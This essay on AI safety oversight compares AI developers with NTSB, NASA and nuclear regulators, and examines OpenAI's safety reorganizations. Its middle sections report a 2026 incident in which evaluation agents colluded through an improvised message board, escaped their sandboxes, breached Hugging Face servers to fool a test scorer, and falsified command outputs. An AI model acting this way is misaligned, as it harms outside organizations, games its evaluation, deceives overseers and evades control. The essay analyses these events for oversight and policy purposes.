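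METR has been open about similar pressure. After METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face breach, they stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR disclosed that it had tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between companies, though it stood by its conclusions.

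Dependence has changed how METR presents its findings, but METR still looks for problems and publishes some that embarrass the companies. The facts in its reports are probably sound, though the tone and comparisons are probably gentler than an entirely independent body would make them. METR's arrangement to work inside Anthropic is only weeks old, so it is unclear whether this will still be true after several years.

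Legal independence doesn't remove the pressure either. In the autumn of 2001, NRC staff suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant and didn't need the owner's goodwill or consent, but when the owner objected, it let the plant run until February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely because it wanted to spare the owner money.

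Davis-Besse suggests that regulators can be lenient without depending on a company's favor, because officials can come to share its concerns. However, an inspector general with access to the NRC's files could investigate the decision and publish a judgment on it, and Congress could question the officials. If METR softened a report to keep its access, the public would mostly have to rely on METR to admit it.

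Transluce's agreement allows a partial check of this kind. Transluce has promised to report which access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If other evaluators did the same, outsiders could count refusals from one assessment to the next, much as the Columbia investigators counted NASA's waivers. The reports would also show if an evaluator stopped requesting access, though readers might take some time to notice.

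## Failure signals: accidents with wreckage and AI incidents

The NRC's inspector general could judge the delay at Davis-Besse because workers had found a hole in the top of the reactor. If acid had done less damage, the same delay might have seemed a sensible compromise. Industrial safety offices learn much from events like this. Skeptics say that AI developers have no such events to learn from, which was a fair description until about 2025.

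### What a crash site provides

When Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, investigators had a date, a place and wreckage. In the debris they found the screw that sets the angle of the horizontal tail, in a position that pushes the nose down. Satellite data showed that the aircraft had risen and dropped much like the Lion Air flight that crashed less than five months earlier. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash, citing the satellite data and the evidence from the site. The second crash pointed to the aircraft's design because its similarity to the first made it harder to blame the pilots or airline maintenance.

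An accident also brings in outside investigators. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency separate from the FAA, does much of this work. It determines the probable cause and recommends ways to prevent another accident. It can't make rules or fine an airline, but the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, has to answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. Plaintiffs can't use the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to fight its conclusions.

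Other operators can act on a finding if they have the same equipment. An airline that flies the same aircraft can replace the same part before it fails. Aviation has thousands of nearly identical machines, so each accident is more informative than it would be in an industry where every product is different.

### Reports from flights that landed safely

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

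The FAA set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in accounts of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. NASA's staff remove the names, look for hazards and send out alerts.

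The FAA promises not to use an ASRS report against the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it some other way. ASRS reports therefore provide much of the information an accident would, including a time, a place and an account from someone who was there.

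Its report counts are less useful because people choose whether to report. A rise in reports about a runway may mean that the runway has become more dangerous or that more pilots trust the system. NASA cautions users against treating the counts as rates.

### Why AI harm can be hard to see

Much of the harm people fear from AI would happen away from the developer. A criminal who uses a model to write fraudulent messages works from their own account, and the victims may never learn that a model was involved. If the criminal runs a downloaded copy of the model on their own computer, the developer has no record of the conversations.

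Harm can also spread thinly over many users. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot for medical advice and bad answers seriously injure one in 10,000 of them. The 100 victims would turn up at different hospitals, and no doctor would see enough cases to notice a pattern, whereas a train crash that injured 100 people would be national news. Such harm calls for different methods from crash investigation. Drug regulators, who have a similar problem with rare side effects, use clinical trials and statistics on large numbers of patients.

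Even when the victim is known, people can disagree about the cause. A man who takes his own life after months of talking to a chatbot may also have been ill, lonely or in debt. His family and the developer can read the same conversations and reach opposite conclusions, and there is no broken part that a laboratory could examine to settle the matter.

The American nuclear industry was able to set up INPO after Three Mile Island because the industry and the people in it had survived the accident. Some researchers think that a sufficiently capable AI system could escape human control permanently or kill most people, and others consider this far-fetched. After such a failure, nobody would be in a position to investigate, so near misses are the only warnings that could arrive in time to be useful.

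### The breach of Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that it had found an intruder in its systems earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that AI agents had carried out from beginning to end, with more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts. The agents had reached some internal datasets and login credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models or datasets. The company reported the attack to law enforcement and said it did not know which model the agents ran on.

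The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. It didn't know that the intruders were its own agents. On July 19, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity in its research systems. The following day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the attack. Hugging Face had also seen the address of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on July 21 and later described this sequence in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

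The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to attack a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full abilities, and had put each agent in a separate sandbox without permission to use the internet or contact other agents. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, as OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them.

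Agents with these tasks kept going. On July 8, one of them left a message where others could find it, which grew into an improvised message board. By July 11, most of the agents using the board were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted until July 13. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

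OpenAI had several earlier warnings. Agents had used a message board during training since May, and an internal team had noticed both the board and unauthorized internet access late that month. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier ExploitGym run. Responders traced it to agents using the improvised board, and the on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the cybersecurity tests on July 7, and a day later agents had a new message board.

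The July 19 alert came from a later episode, in which agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. If they had left that network alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

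### Three accounts of one attack

Hugging Face and OpenAI each published an account, and METR and Redwood Research published one from their joint investigation. For that investigation, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was working under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

Hugging Face could establish what the agents did to its servers, and eventually reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, but it had to infer their motive from outside. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the company's conclusion that the agents had wanted to steal the test's solutions.

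METR and Redwood could read the agents' step-by-step reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the board. Roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

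OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the effort did not improve their scores.

The best remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they were looking for solutions, a developer could reduce the incentive by keeping solutions off the internet. If they were trying to get past a check that didn't exist, it would help more to let agents report that a task is impossible without being penalized. METR's explanation seems better supported because it is based on the agents' own reasoning, and OpenAI's summary is largely consistent with it. METR also found some agents looking for solutions, so Hugging Face was not entirely wrong.

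OpenAI, which had the best view of how the behavior developed, reviewed its training records and found that attempts to probe the computer systems around a task had become more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. Some of these attempts had earned rewards, which would have encouraged more of them. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. It did not explain why its staff let the June run continue, and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR reported that the instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness.

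METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about tampering. OpenAI wrote that it had observed attempts to falsify records, but that none had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, more than 7 percent of its set, in which agents had replaced the real output of a command with a false one. All were small, obvious experiments. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI meant a different set of logs.

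#### What METR and Redwood could not check

METR and Redwood had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch, and they tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were studying. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but wrote that it might not have noticed. The investigators also could not question the main research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. Their records covered slightly more than 90 percent of the activity on the board by the agents under investigation.

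The agreed scope also limited the investigation. METR and Redwood answered seven questions about the agents' behavior between June 26 and July 13, dates that OpenAI chose. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its plans for preventing a repeat. They also did not examine how the behavior arose in training or whether the same agents would have done something worse. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists most of these exclusions.

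The Challenger and Columbia investigations became famous for asking how people had handled warnings. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission established that a seal had failed, then asked who had known about the seals, whom they had told and why the launch went ahead. METR and Redwood investigated what the agents did, but nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable investigation of the people who responded to the warnings in May, June and early July.

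### Investigators with a subpoena and investigators with an invitation

The NTSB can investigate an airline accident without the airline's invitation. The airline must notify the board immediately and preserve the wreckage and records until investigators take custody of them. The board can issue subpoenas and inspection notices. Under a law published on GovInfo, it can ask a federal court to enforce any that are ignored, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

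The NTSB still relies on the companies it investigates. It invites manufacturers and airlines to join investigations as "parties" because their engineers know the equipment, but the board controls the evidence and the conclusions. In June 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to information from an open investigation because a Boeing executive had discussed the case with reporters.

OpenAI decided which data to provide, could redact anything that was not already public, and limited METR to thirty quotations of the agents' raw reasoning. METR stated that, apart from redactions it described, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI twice invited them back and provided more data. In one respect, METR and Redwood had better evidence than aircraft investigators usually get, because the transcripts contained much of the agents' reasoning,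 whereas a cockpit recorder captures what pilots say but not what they think.

Resources also differ greatly. According to the NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission*, the board had 416 employees in September 2025, down from 445 in fiscal year 2024, to investigate accidents in every form of transport. A major crash investigation usually takes a year or more. METR and Redwood had three people and published their report 44 days after the attack ended, fast enough to help other developers running similar tests that summer.

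Arnold and Llerena, two critics quoted by Common Dreams, said that the only people known to have examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. That is true of OpenAI's side, but Hugging Face investigated its own servers without anyone's permission. The critics proposed a federal body modeled on the NTSB that could demand documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR.

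Members of Congress have introduced bills along these lines. Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a five-member board with subpoena power and require it to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that a House bill from November 2026 would place a similar board inside the federal cybersecurity agency, without any power to enforce rules or assign liability. The NTSB doesn't regulate airlines either, so the lack of enforcement power isn't a serious weakness. The boards' narrow scope could matter more, because both would concentrate on cyberattacks and probably wouldn't investigate a model that gave a million people bad medical advice.

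Markey's bill would also set up voluntary, anonymous reporting of near misses, and Barkett and colleagues recommend something like ASRS for AI. But an AI employee who reports a near miss may fear their employer more than any regulator, especially after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October. If only six people knew about the incident, removing the employee's name would protect them less than it protects a pilot, who is one of many thousands.

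### Other incidents in 2026

The Hugging Face attack was not an isolated case. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Some of those evaluations dated back to April, at least three months before the disclosure. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

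METR had documented dozens of smaller incidents across the major AI companies before July. It wants developers to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, The Decoder reported. It also noted that agents from other companies had set up improvised message boards.

An airline that has a serious near miss often has to report it, but the equivalent duty on AI developers is narrow. California's SB 53 requires them to tell the state about four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could reasonably argue that a break-in at another company, with no injuries, is none of these. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would also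 require incident reports, but it was still in committee when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) described it in September.

These cases show that AI failures can have a date, a victim and evidence. They all involved agents that a developer ran on its own systems, where it kept records. Fraud, bad advice and other harms in everyday use are still about as hard to trace as skeptics say.

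### Twenty-four safe flights

The shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger were consistent with a risk of up to about 12 percent per flight of losing the shuttle. Engineers estimated the risk at 1 in 100, while managers estimated it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Both figures lie far below the bound, so the record couldn't show which was right. The chance of 24 safe flights was about 79 percent (0.99^24) under the engineers' figure and almost 100 percent under the managers'. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should have been only 56 percent confident in the managers' figure after those flights. NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights before the engineers' estimate looked doubtful by the usual 5 percent convention. The shuttle's final record,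 two losses in 135 flights, is close to what the engineers expected. Under the managers' figure, the chance of two or more losses was about one in a million.

Hot gas had damaged the booster seals on several of the 24 earlier flights, and this damage was better evidence of the risk than the count of safe landings. The Rogers Commission compared it with the temperature of the joints. Seals were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees Fahrenheit or above, and on all four flights at 63 degrees or below. The night before the launch, managers had looked at temperatures only for the flights with damage, which included warm days as well as cold ones, and saw no pattern. The pattern appeared once the flights without damage were included. On its final launch, Challenger's seals were more than 20 degrees colder than those on any earlier flight.

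Managers had also treated the damage as reassuring. On one flight, gas had burned a third of the way through a seal, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design did not allow the seal to burn at all. Similarly, a crack a third of the way through a bridge beam under an ordinary load is not evidence that the bridge is three times as strong as it needs to be.

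#### Safe releases of AI models

If an AI developer had released 20 models without a disaster, and each release carried the same risk, the upper bound on that risk would be about 14 percent, slightly higher than the shuttle's. But shuttle flights used much the same design each time, whereas a developer releases a new model because it can do things the old one couldn't.

The risk might therefore rise with each release. Suppose it doubles every time and the next model has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. The latest of the 20 releases then had a 25 percent chance, the one before it 12.5 percent, and so on back to the first. The chance of getting through all 20 safely is 0.75 × 0.875 × 0.9375 and so on, or about 58 percent. So a clean record would be more likely than not, even though the next release had a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. Nobody knows whether risk grows like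 this, and better safeguards could make it fall. We can't tell from the record which is happening.

The shuttle's record of fatal accidents was at least complete, because nobody could miss the loss of a crew. But if people discover only one in four serious failures of AI models, the 14 percent bound rises to about 56 percent.

A long record is much better evidence about ordinary faults in one model. If a model has handled a billion conversations and somebody checks a fair sample, its developer can learn a lot about how often it insults users or invents legal cases. This evidence stops being useful when the developer replaces the model or gives it new tools. Even before then, it provides little evidence about failures so serious that a single one would be a disaster.

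### Warnings before the breach

The Hugging Face attack fits Barkett and colleagues' idea of structural secrecy better than false assurance from earlier success, which they use it to illustrate. A team at OpenAI saw the message board in May, but OpenAI says the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" in July to the leaders handling the repair. Similarly, staff at Marshall knew about the launch constraint and senior managers did not. The May warning is much stronger evidence of structural secrecy at an AI developer than the departures of safety researchers. The June decision to let the test continue could be an early case of normalization, but one decision is not enough to show a drift.

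The lesson about counting uneventful cases also applies to AI. OpenAI measured how often its models probed their surroundings over the course of training, but it found the rise only after the attack, just as investigators rather than NASA's safety staff put the seal data together. A developer could chart this during training, but the chart would need to include all runs, even those in which the model behaved well, to show a rate.

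Repairs prevent repeat failures less reliably in AI than in aviation. When an airline replaces a faulty part, that part stops causing trouble. OpenAI repaired the service that agents had taken over on July 5, and within three days other agents had found another way out of their sandboxes. The flaw in the service mattered less than the models' tendency to look for flaws. OpenAI reported that the rate at which models compromised systems in a new version of the test could drop more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses in its public products. This is encouraging, but the result comes from the company's own preliminary experiments. A near-miss report about an AI model should therefore record what the model was trying to do as well as the flaw it exploited, because other developers who fix only that flaw will still have models that look for others.

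One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, said the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". OpenAI also called it a warning shot. The attack was easy to understand because the agents described their plans in plain language, in records that OpenAI kept. But they were already experimenting with false records, though METR found that they were rarely trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. Hot gas left soot on a booster seal whether or not anyone at NASA wanted to see it, but a more capable model might leave no trace. A developer that sees fewer near misses next year will therefore have to find out whether its models are behaving better or hiding more.

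## Staff: independent checkers and researchers who improve the product

OpenAI's early warning about the agents' message board did not get from one of its teams to its leaders. Whether such a warning gets through depends partly on whom safety staff report to and how closely they follow the work. Inquiries into industrial disasters have tended to recommend making safety staff more independent of the managers whose work they check. At an AI developer, that advice suits staff who test models before release much better than researchers who work out how to train them.

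### Distance from production managers

A plant or program manager has a deadline to meet, and repairs come out of the manager's budget. If safety staff report to that manager, the manager also decides their pay, their promotions and whether they get another engineer next year. Even without threats, staff learn which findings their boss welcomes.

The Rogers Commission asked NASA to create a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator, and NASA did so in 1986. But the shuttle program kept paying for safety work at the space centers. In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the headquarters office could advise the centers' safety staff but had little control over them.

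Some safety offices were independent but knew too little. Before Challenger, the headquarters office with overall responsibility for safety had 20 people. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth on flight safety. Although they didn't work for Marshall's managers, they didn't know enough to challenge those managers about a booster joint.

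Safety staff also need their own analysis to bring to meetings. When managers decided that the foam strike had not endangered Columbia, the safety staff in those meetings were "present but passive", according to the board, and had no analysis to set against the managers' view.

### Woods's four requirements

David Woods, an Ohio State University researcher who studies how people run complex systems, advised the Columbia board. When Congress later reviewed NASA's reforms, its staff asked him how to design an effective safety organization. Woods (2006), in *How to design a safety organization*, answered that it has to be independent, involved, informed and informative.

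An independent office can challenge senior managers' beliefs about risk. Woods thought this required funding that those managers don't control, and leaders who are accountable to someone outside the normal chain of command. An involved office takes part in ordinary decisions, such as setting technical standards, granting waivers, reviewing readiness and deciding what counts as an anomaly. An informed office learns firsthand how people do the work, which may differ from what managers imagine. An informative office uses that knowledge to show managers where they are wrong and to direct effort to the weak points.

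Woods stressed that these requirements conflict. Safety staff have to take part in daily decisions to keep track of what is going on, but doing so leads them to share the assumptions behind those decisions. Reporting directly to senior managers doesn't solve this, because an office can have a voice among them and still be cut off from operations. Managers who feel threatened may also keep safety staff busy "tabulating irrelevant counts".

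Woods called the usual result "cold water and an empty gun". The safety office throws cold water on production by raising questions that hold up work. When a production manager asks for help solving the problem within the budget and schedule, the office has nothing to offer. Managers learn to work around the office. Woods proposed giving it substantial money of its own to spend on things like training people to respond to anomalies. NASA did something similar after Columbia when it set up an engineering center at Langley, in Virginia, whose staff run their own tests and analyses on risky projects.

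Woods also saw that people listen to the safety office after an accident. As memories fade and schedules tighten, managers spend less on safety just when they need to spend more. His scheme depends on leaders agreeing in good years to pay for a group that will question them when things go badly.

Woods didn't want a single powerful office to command everyone else. He borrowed from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that people often manage shared fisheries and irrigation water well through several overlapping authorities, none of which can dictate to the rest. Safety margins resemble a fishery in that each manager gains by using up a little more. The comparison is suggestive, but the chapter is a design proposal based on accident reports and studies of decision-making. Woods did not compare organizations that met his requirements with those that didn't.

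### Research that makes a better product

Unlike refinery inspectors, who do not increase gasoline output, alignment researchers at AI developers often improve the product. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers developed this method partly to get models to do what people want when nobody can write the goal as a formula.

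In 2022, Long Ouyang, Jan Leike and other OpenAI researchers applied it to the language model GPT-3. Human raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used much the same approach for ChatGPT later that year.

Researchers doing this work need access to the newest models, a lot of computing power, and the cooperation of the people who run the training. A method developed on an old model may fail on the next one, and it protects nobody until the training staff adopt it. Someone working on the training run that rewarded OpenAI's agents for probing their surroundings could have changed the rewards, while an inspector who arrived afterwards could only have examined the finished model.

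Alignment researchers can also solve Woods's empty gun problem, because they can propose fixes for the problems they report. A safety team that moves closer to production may therefore become more useful.

A company may fund safety research selectively. It gains directly from research that makes models more obliging, but has less commercial reason to pay for research on detecting deception in models that don't exist yet. If both kinds of researcher join the general research department, the first group may grow while the second loses people and computers, and the company could still truthfully report that it employs more safety researchers than ever.

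Assurance staff's most valuable finding is that a model isn't ready, which nobody in production wants to hear. If they report to the executive who promised the model by a certain date, they face the same pressure as NASA's safety staff. They need to be close to training, since someone who doesn't know how the developer graded a model may misread its test results. But they can have that access without reporting to the same boss as the people training the model, as the NRC's resident inspectors show.

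### OpenAI's reorganizations

OpenAI has reorganized its safety work several times since 2024. Critics often list these changes together, although they affected quite different kinds of work.

#### Superalignment, AGI readiness and mission alignment

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then its chief scientist. Fortune (2024) described their task as solving the core technical challenges of aligning AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI gave them four years and promised them 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured.

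Both leaders left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members into other research groups, saying this would integrate the work more deeply. Explaining his departure, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Unnamed people familiar with the team told reporters that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for compute and never given it close to 20 percent. Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

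The team did research, so the case for integration was reasonable. But Leike had complained about resources, and his complaint became harder to check once the team was gone, because outsiders could no longer ask about its share of compute. Leike soon joined Anthropic to continue similar work. An alignment researcher can do useful work at any developer with strong models, so OpenAI lost more from his move than the field did. When NASA's inspectors left, by contrast, nobody inspected the shuttle in their place.

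In October 2024, OpenAI dissolved its AGI readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most kinds of work about as well as people. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left to do policy research with more freedom to publish, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready. OpenAI said it supported his decision. A colleague of his also left, telling staff that she could pursue OpenAI's mission more effectively from outside. The team's work was closest to assurance, but it assessed the company's overall preparations and did not test particular models.

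OpenAI formed its mission alignment team in September 2024 to explain the company's mission to employees and the public, a very different job from superalignment's despite the similar name. OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026, called this routine, and made its head, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, included it in a long line of safety teams that OpenAI had closed. The team did little or no research, assurance or operations, so it probably doesn't belong in a comparison with NASA's inspectors.

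#### The July 2026 merger

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, previously head of alignment. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. His work had included both research, such as designing rewards for training, and assurance, through evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Stan noted that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

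PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo and a statement to Wired in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the company's reasons. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". He also wrote that much faster model training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate.

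The newsletter writer aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, thought the new reporting line mattered far more than the number of departures. Safety teams now answered to Glaese, and Glaese answered to Chen, whose job is to produce new models.

Chen's argument is good for research, and aidatumpoint's is good for assurance. Both kinds of work moved to the same place, but the memo gives no separate reason for moving the evaluations. Glaese knows the subject from her background in alignment, but her boss still needs models finished. The faster schedule also supports aidatumpoint's concern because it gives testers more work in less time, as the rising flight rate did to NASA's safety staff.

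#### Was the preparedness team disbanded?

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to judge whether its models could cause catastrophic harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. This was a clear example of assurance work at an AI developer. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July as part of a wider restructuring (cited in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

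An OpenAI spokesperson told journalists, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), the spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. An update to Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that this matched the arrangement the Financial Times had described, in which senior staff in existing teams divided responsibility by subject. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

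So the two sides agree on most of the facts and disagree about the word "disbanded". Constantin objected that no single team now had a full overview. OpenAI could reply that Jain has one. One person with several specialists reporting to her can have that overview if she has time and they tell her what she needs to know. But Jain had become interim head of safety systems only weeks earlier.

The Hugging Face attack shows why the overall view matters. A cybersecurity team might have recorded a network fault and high scores on a hacking test, but someone responsible for the risk of models acting on their own would have seen a much more serious problem.

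#### Departures and returns

Other safety staff left over the following months. In October, OpenAI dismissed the three researchers who had dealt with outside evaluators, and David Robinson resigned. Robinson had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. He objected to releasing systems first and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. In an essay quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he called for AI companies to use safety expertise from other fields. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

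Robinson's account is valuable because he did assurance work and saw the evidence for a dozen releases. The reports kept appearing throughout his time there, so outsiders who took regular publication as a sign that all was well would have missed his concerns. Woods had warned that safety staff might only produce a paper trail.

Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's first head of Preparedness, moved to research on AI reasoning in 2024, left the company in May 2026 and returned in October. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked him to help decide how the pace of AI progress should affect the company's strategy. Neither man gave Madry's formal title, so it isn't clear whether he has any authority over assurance.

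OpenAI also reorganizes teams that have nothing to do with safety. It closed its separate robotics team in November 2026 and divided the staff between research and product groups, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported in August that the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer were leaving in the same week as several people responsible for safety and ethics. One source called the departures an overdue clearing out of weak leaders.

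This is decent evidence against the idea that OpenAI singled out safety. But a change can weaken assurance unintentionally, as when BP replaced Amoco's central safety group after their merger. Roboticists can go on building robots after they join a research department, but testers who join one may end up judging their own boss's work.

Frequent changes of leadership also cause problems, because a new head has to learn which warnings are ordinary and which staff tend to be right, and may not know that a similar problem came up three years ago. Heidecke ran safety systems for about two years and Madry led Preparedness for less than one, both much shorter than a Naval Reactors director's term.

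### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also keep alignment researchers close to the people who build their models. They differ more in how they handle assurance.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the company's safety framework. In October 2024, Anthropic gave this role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. This made one person responsible for both assurance and scientific progress, and OpenAI later did much the same with Glaese. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, sat with the policy staff in 2025 rather than with the model builders. This gave it some distance from the training schedule. METR's staff now provide a further check from inside the company.

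Google DeepMind described its arrangements in 2024 and 2025. Its AI Safety and Alignment organization contained both long-term researchers and the staff who did safety training for Gemini, Google's main model. An internal Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, reviewed the company's work against its principles. Co-founder Shane Legg led a separate council on the risks of artificial general intelligence. A review council can be more independent than a tester who reports to a research manager, but its members have other jobs and depend on what project staff bring to them.

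None of these public descriptions shows an assurance office that meets Woods's test for independence, with protected funding and leaders accountable outside management. OpenAI is not unusual in this, but it differs in how often it has moved the work and how much its former employees have told the public.

### What counts as a cut

Much of the cost-cutting at Texas City happened outside the safety office. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the refinery's maintenance spending fell by 41 percent between 1992 and 1999, mostly under Amoco. BP called for a 25 percent cut in fixed costs across its refineries in 1999 and sought another 25 percent cut for 2005, although much of the Texas City equipment was in poor repair. The central training department shrank from 28 people to 8. One operator, instead of two, ran the control board for three units, including the one that exploded.

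The percentages for these cuts need interpretation. Maintenance spending rose again in the years just before the explosion, but much of the new money went on meeting environmental rules and dealing with breakdowns rather than preventing them. The cuts also took years to have their worst effect, so a manager who checked in 2002 would have found a refinery that cost less to run and was still operating.

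An AI developer can weaken its safety work by losing researchers or by giving them too little compute. A team that keeps its staff but loses its compute is in a similar position to a maintenance crew that loses its spare parts. An alignment experiment may involve training a model many times with small changes, and an evaluation may need thousands of runs.

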